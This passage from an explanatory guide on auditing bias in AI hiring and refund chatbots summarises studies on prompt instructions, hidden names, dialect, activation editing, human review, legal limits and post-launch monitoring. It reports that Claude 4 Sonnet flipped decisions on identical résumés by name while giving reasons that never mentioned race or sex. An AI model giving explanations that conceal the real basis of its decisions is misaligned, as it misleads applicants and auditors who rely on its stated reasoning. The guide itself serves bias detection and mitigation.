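Early results were hopeful. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) put 70 yes-or-no questions to Claude 2.0, including whether to approve a refund or make a job offer, and varied the age, race and gender of the person concerned. Without special instructions, the model favoured women and non-white people but treated people over 60 less favourably.

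The researchers measured this with a discrimination score, the difference in the log-odds of a "yes" between a group and a 60-year-old white man. The best instructions told the model that discrimination was illegal, or asked it to decide as if the personal details were missing. They reduced the average score to about 0.15 while leaving most decisions much as before. That is a large improvement, but a score of 0.15 still raises a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 54%, and that 4-point increase would exceed the 1-point margin in the hiring example.

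In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that such instructions can stop working when the prompt looks more like a real employer's. They added names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman to about 110 IT résumés, then asked models whom to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, one of which came from Tamkin and colleagues.

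With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were about 2 points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text from the company's public careers page. With details from Meta, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, though the gaps between the sexes were generally smaller. The gaps stayed about as large when the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity, so that language does not explain them.

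Small changes to the task had unpredictable effects. Asking the three commercial models to give brief reasons before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

An auditor cannot diagnose bias by asking a chatbot to explain its decisions, because the models' stated reasons did not reveal it. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and never mentioned race or sex in its reasoning. It accepted "Tamika Williams" partly because her military experience was transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly military.

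These models are no longer current, and the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. Even so, an employer cannot assume that an instruction will help, and should test it inside the complete prompt, including the company description and the number of vacancies. The instruction is worth keeping if it helps there.

### Hiding names

Removing names before the model scores an answer is easy and prevents the model from reacting to them directly, but other details can reveal the same information. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on nameless résumés from an invented Singaporean applicant pool that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models could identify ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, mainly using languages for ethnicity and the other details for gender. They tended to favour résumés that suggested Chinese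 or Caucasian men. On average, the best- and worst-treated groups differed by 6 to 7 percentage points in how often they won a comparison or reached the top score.

A model that can infer someone's background does not necessarily act on it. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gave every résumé the same language entry and varied only the community activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended background 76% of the time. But when the models scored the résumés for a job, any shared effect of ethnic background was below 0.13 points out of 100. Most models shortlisted every candidate, so the study could not rule out a gap in a more selective process.

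The difference between the two studies may partly reflect how they measured bias. Tan and colleagues counted how often a résumé reached the top score, so losing a single point could knock a candidate out of first place. Chen and Xiao also show how a test can create a gap. When they forced models to choose between two equally qualified candidates, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. This produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination, but the gap disappeared when they allowed ties.

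For the screening chatbot, the employer should hide names and remove hobbies and languages the job does not require. It should store the names separately, because the auditor may need them later. Removing too much can hurt applicants, for example by deleting the volunteer work in which someone learned to drive a forklift.

### Handling dialect better

Dialect is harder to hide because it is part of what the customer says. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, compared three fixes on 15 pairs of sentences in Standard American and African American English. The models guessed details about each writer, such as personality, job and trustworthiness. Another model scored the answers for bias from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher the scores were for African American English.

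| Fix | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Instruction to ignore dialect | 0.67 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Instruction to reason about possible bias | 0.68 | 1.95 | 0.30 |
| Separate steps to write, criticise and revise | 0.38 | 0.51 | −0.04 |

Both instructions reduced the gap for Claude but increased it for Llama. The multi-agent version had the smallest gap for all three models. In this version, one agent drafts an answer, a second looks for unsupported assumptions and a third rewrites the draft. This takes at least three model calls per answer, which makes the chatbot slower and more expensive.

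This is weak evidence for customer service. The study used few sentences, and some pairs, such as "exhausted" and "tired as hell", differed in more than dialect. Guessing a writer's job is also very different from processing a refund. A retailer that tries the multi-agent design should measure refunds and needless questions, not just stereotypes.

A more direct fix is to correct the specific misunderstanding. If "this kettle broken" starts a product search, the retailer can add similar messages from real speakers to the examples used to train the chatbot to recognise complaints. Converting every message into standard English first is riskier, because a conversion error could change the facts the chatbot receives.

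### Changing or editing the model

Replacing the model can help, but neither the new model's size nor its maker predicts the result. Tan and colleagues found that models from the same family could differ widely. The retailer should test several candidates in its own product and choose among those that also meet its accuracy standards.

An organisation that runs the model on its own computers can also edit how the model processes identity. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists for descriptions of Black people and of White people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction associated with race. They did the same for sex. While the model ran, their software moved its internal numbers to the midpoint between the two groups:

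v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original list, u is the direction associated with race or sex, v · u measures how far the list lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint. The edit changes only the part of the list that lies along u.

In four open models, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when race was implied only by a college, such as Howard University, which is historically Black.

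As a side effect, the edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. With the realistic prompt, it also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0% of candidates and lowered Mistral's from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias. That cannot fully explain Gemma's 13.5-point rise, because raising every group to the level of the best-treated one would have added at most about 12 points. An employer would have to check whether the extra candidates were qualified, and perhaps reset the cut-off.

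Most organisations that rent a model over the internet cannot use this method. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on bias between Black and White candidates and between men and women, so an edit for age or disability would need its own evidence.

### Narrowing the task and adding human review

The retailer can often avoid the problem by giving the model less to decide. The chatbot could collect the order number and the fault, while an ordinary program checks the delivery date against the 30-day policy and issues the refund. The customer's name then cannot affect whether she qualifies. The chatbot could still misread her message, so the auditor has to test that step. Staff also need a way to handle cases the program does not cover. A fixed rule can also have a disparate impact, as with the penalty for declining Sunday shifts.

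Human review may not correct a biased system, because people tend to follow the recommendations they are supposed to check. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose three of five candidates to interview for various jobs. Without AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

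In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 candidate searches made at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between 2023 and 2025. Recruiters working alone produced lists that were fairer by gender than the software's recommendations. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

The recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed. Kaya and Bogers also had to infer gender for about 36% of the candidates, and could not determine it for another 23%. Still, different working conditions may explain much of the contrast with Wilson and colleagues. Jobindex hid names, photos and gender, and its recruiters could search the whole database. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment saw names and had four minutes to choose from five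 résumés.

An employer should keep names and the chatbot's score from recruiters until they have judged the answers. It should also include some matched pairs among the applications recruiters review, to check whether the final decisions are fairer than the chatbot's.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a practice that serves the employer's purpose about as well but disadvantages a protected group less. To find one, the employer compares several versions of the chatbot on fairness and usefulness.

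Suppose the warehouse compares three ways to treat gaps between jobs. It estimates how useful each one is by having current forklift drivers with good safety records take the interview.

| Version | Impact ratio for women | Good current drivers who pass | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct points for gaps over six months | 0.73 | 81% | None |
| Deduct points for gaps over five years | 0.95 | 88% | None |
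| Ignore gaps and give a driving test | 1.00 | 92% | $40 per applicant |

The second version is better than the first on both measures and costs no more, so the employer would struggle to justify keeping the first. The third is better still, but the employer could object to its cost. The employer should also check that each version rejects poor drivers, since a chatbot that passed everyone would score 100% in the third column.

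The employer may not add points to women's scores. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Using Barach's rescoring method to raise only certain groups' scores would create the same problem. Barach presents the method as a way to detect and explain bias, not as an automatic remedy.

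In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the firefighter case, the Supreme Court held that an employer may discard results after people have taken a test only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it fairly for everyone. Changing a question or rule for all applicants before launch is therefore much safer than changing results afterwards. It is less clear how a court would treat an edit to a model's internal representation of race. The edit applies the same formula to everyone but deliberately targets race, so an employer should get legal advice first.

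### Retesting after a fix

The auditor should judge a fix on scenarios the team has not seen, because a team working from the failed cases might fix how the chatbot handles lost order numbers for kettles but not for toasters. Harvey and colleagues generate new test messages for each audit instead of using a fixed collection, which makes it easier to test on unseen scenarios.

A fix can shrink the gap between groups without helping the group that was worse off. If the chatbot resolved 92% of Emily's problems and 84% of Lakisha's before the fix, and now resolves 85% and 84%, the gap has fallen from 8 points to 1 only because the chatbot got worse for Emily. The retest should report accuracy for every group, including groups that had no problem before, because a fix for one dialect could make the chatbot worse at another.

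The auditor should run the old and new versions on the same new cases, which usually gives a more precise comparison than using separate samples. With separate samples of 250 disputes, a drop in the gap from 8 points to 5 would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so the fix might have done nothing. The new version must still meet the original release conditions, however much it has improved.

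### What triggers a new audit

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, or new version of the same model | Everything |
| New instructions or company description | The main comparisons, with the complete prompt |
| New tool, memory or document collection | Every task that uses it |
| New language | Everything, in that language |
| New job type or returns policy | Every decision about that job or under that policy |
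| New cut-off or far fewer vacancies | Interview decisions and impact ratios |
| New market or group of customers | The dialects, names and scenarios that come with it |

Gao and colleagues found that even the direction of name bias can change between model generations, so a new model needs a full audit. Prompt changes can matter as much. Karvonen and Marks created large gaps by adding a careers page or asking for only the best candidates.

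A new language can carry identity signals that the old one lacked. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender remained recoverable from German résumés written by language models, even after the researchers had anonymised them and made the wording gender-neutral. German job titles often indicate the worker's gender (a male warehouse worker is a *Lagerarbeiter* and a female one a *Lagerarbeiterin*), so removing the applicant's name would not hide it.

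For a small change, such as correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions, the auditor can run a few hundred pairs and expand the test if the results shift. The organisation should also repeat the full audit at least once a year, because many small changes can add up and customers may start using the chatbot in new ways.

### Monitoring after launch

After launch, the organisation has data on real outcomes but usually doesn't know which group each person belongs to. It can ask people in a voluntary survey after the conversation, and store the answers where the chatbot cannot read them. But those who respond may differ from those who don't. If customers who gave up on a refund rarely answer, the survey will miss the people the chatbot served worst.

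Guessing group membership from names avoids this problem but introduces errors. Suppose 70% of the customers that software labels as Black are Black, along with 10% of those it labels as White. If the errors are unrelated to how the chatbot treats people, then:

measured gap = true gap × (0.70 − 0.10)

A true gap of 8 points would appear as 4.8. The measured gap may also be too large if the chatbot reacts to distinctive names, because the people whom the software identifies correctly are then also those the chatbot treats worst. The software's guesses can suggest where to investigate, but nobody should use them to decide an individual's case. They may also create sensitive personal data, so the organisation needs to check privacy law first.

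Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a chatbot that times out when someone uses a screen reader. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how common a fault is, because customers cannot compare their treatment with anyone else's. The auditor should turn each credible complaint into new matched pairs.

An employer can also rescore real applications with the identity signals removed, and have a recruiter review any rejection that would change. In Barach's test on census data, reviewing the 5% of decisions ranked highest by this kind of method found 55% of the rejections caused by protected traits, compared with 6% when cases were chosen by group membership. The method detects bias only from signals that the auditor knows to remove, so it would miss the effect of an overlooked hobby or turn of phrase.

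Repeated matched pairs are the most useful check because the auditor controls the identity signals. The retailer could run 300 pairs a week through test accounts on the live chatbot, with payments switched off at the last step. Some pairs should repeat each week to reveal changes in the system, and the rest should be new. If nearly all are new, four weeks of testing gives about enough data to detect a 2-point gap in routine refunds.

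Weekly results will sometimes look bad by chance, so the retailer should decide beforehand what size of gap calls for a larger test. If a false accusation of fraud can be reproduced, whoever has authority over the release should switch off the task that produced it immediately, without waiting for a larger test, and staff should contact the customers already affected.
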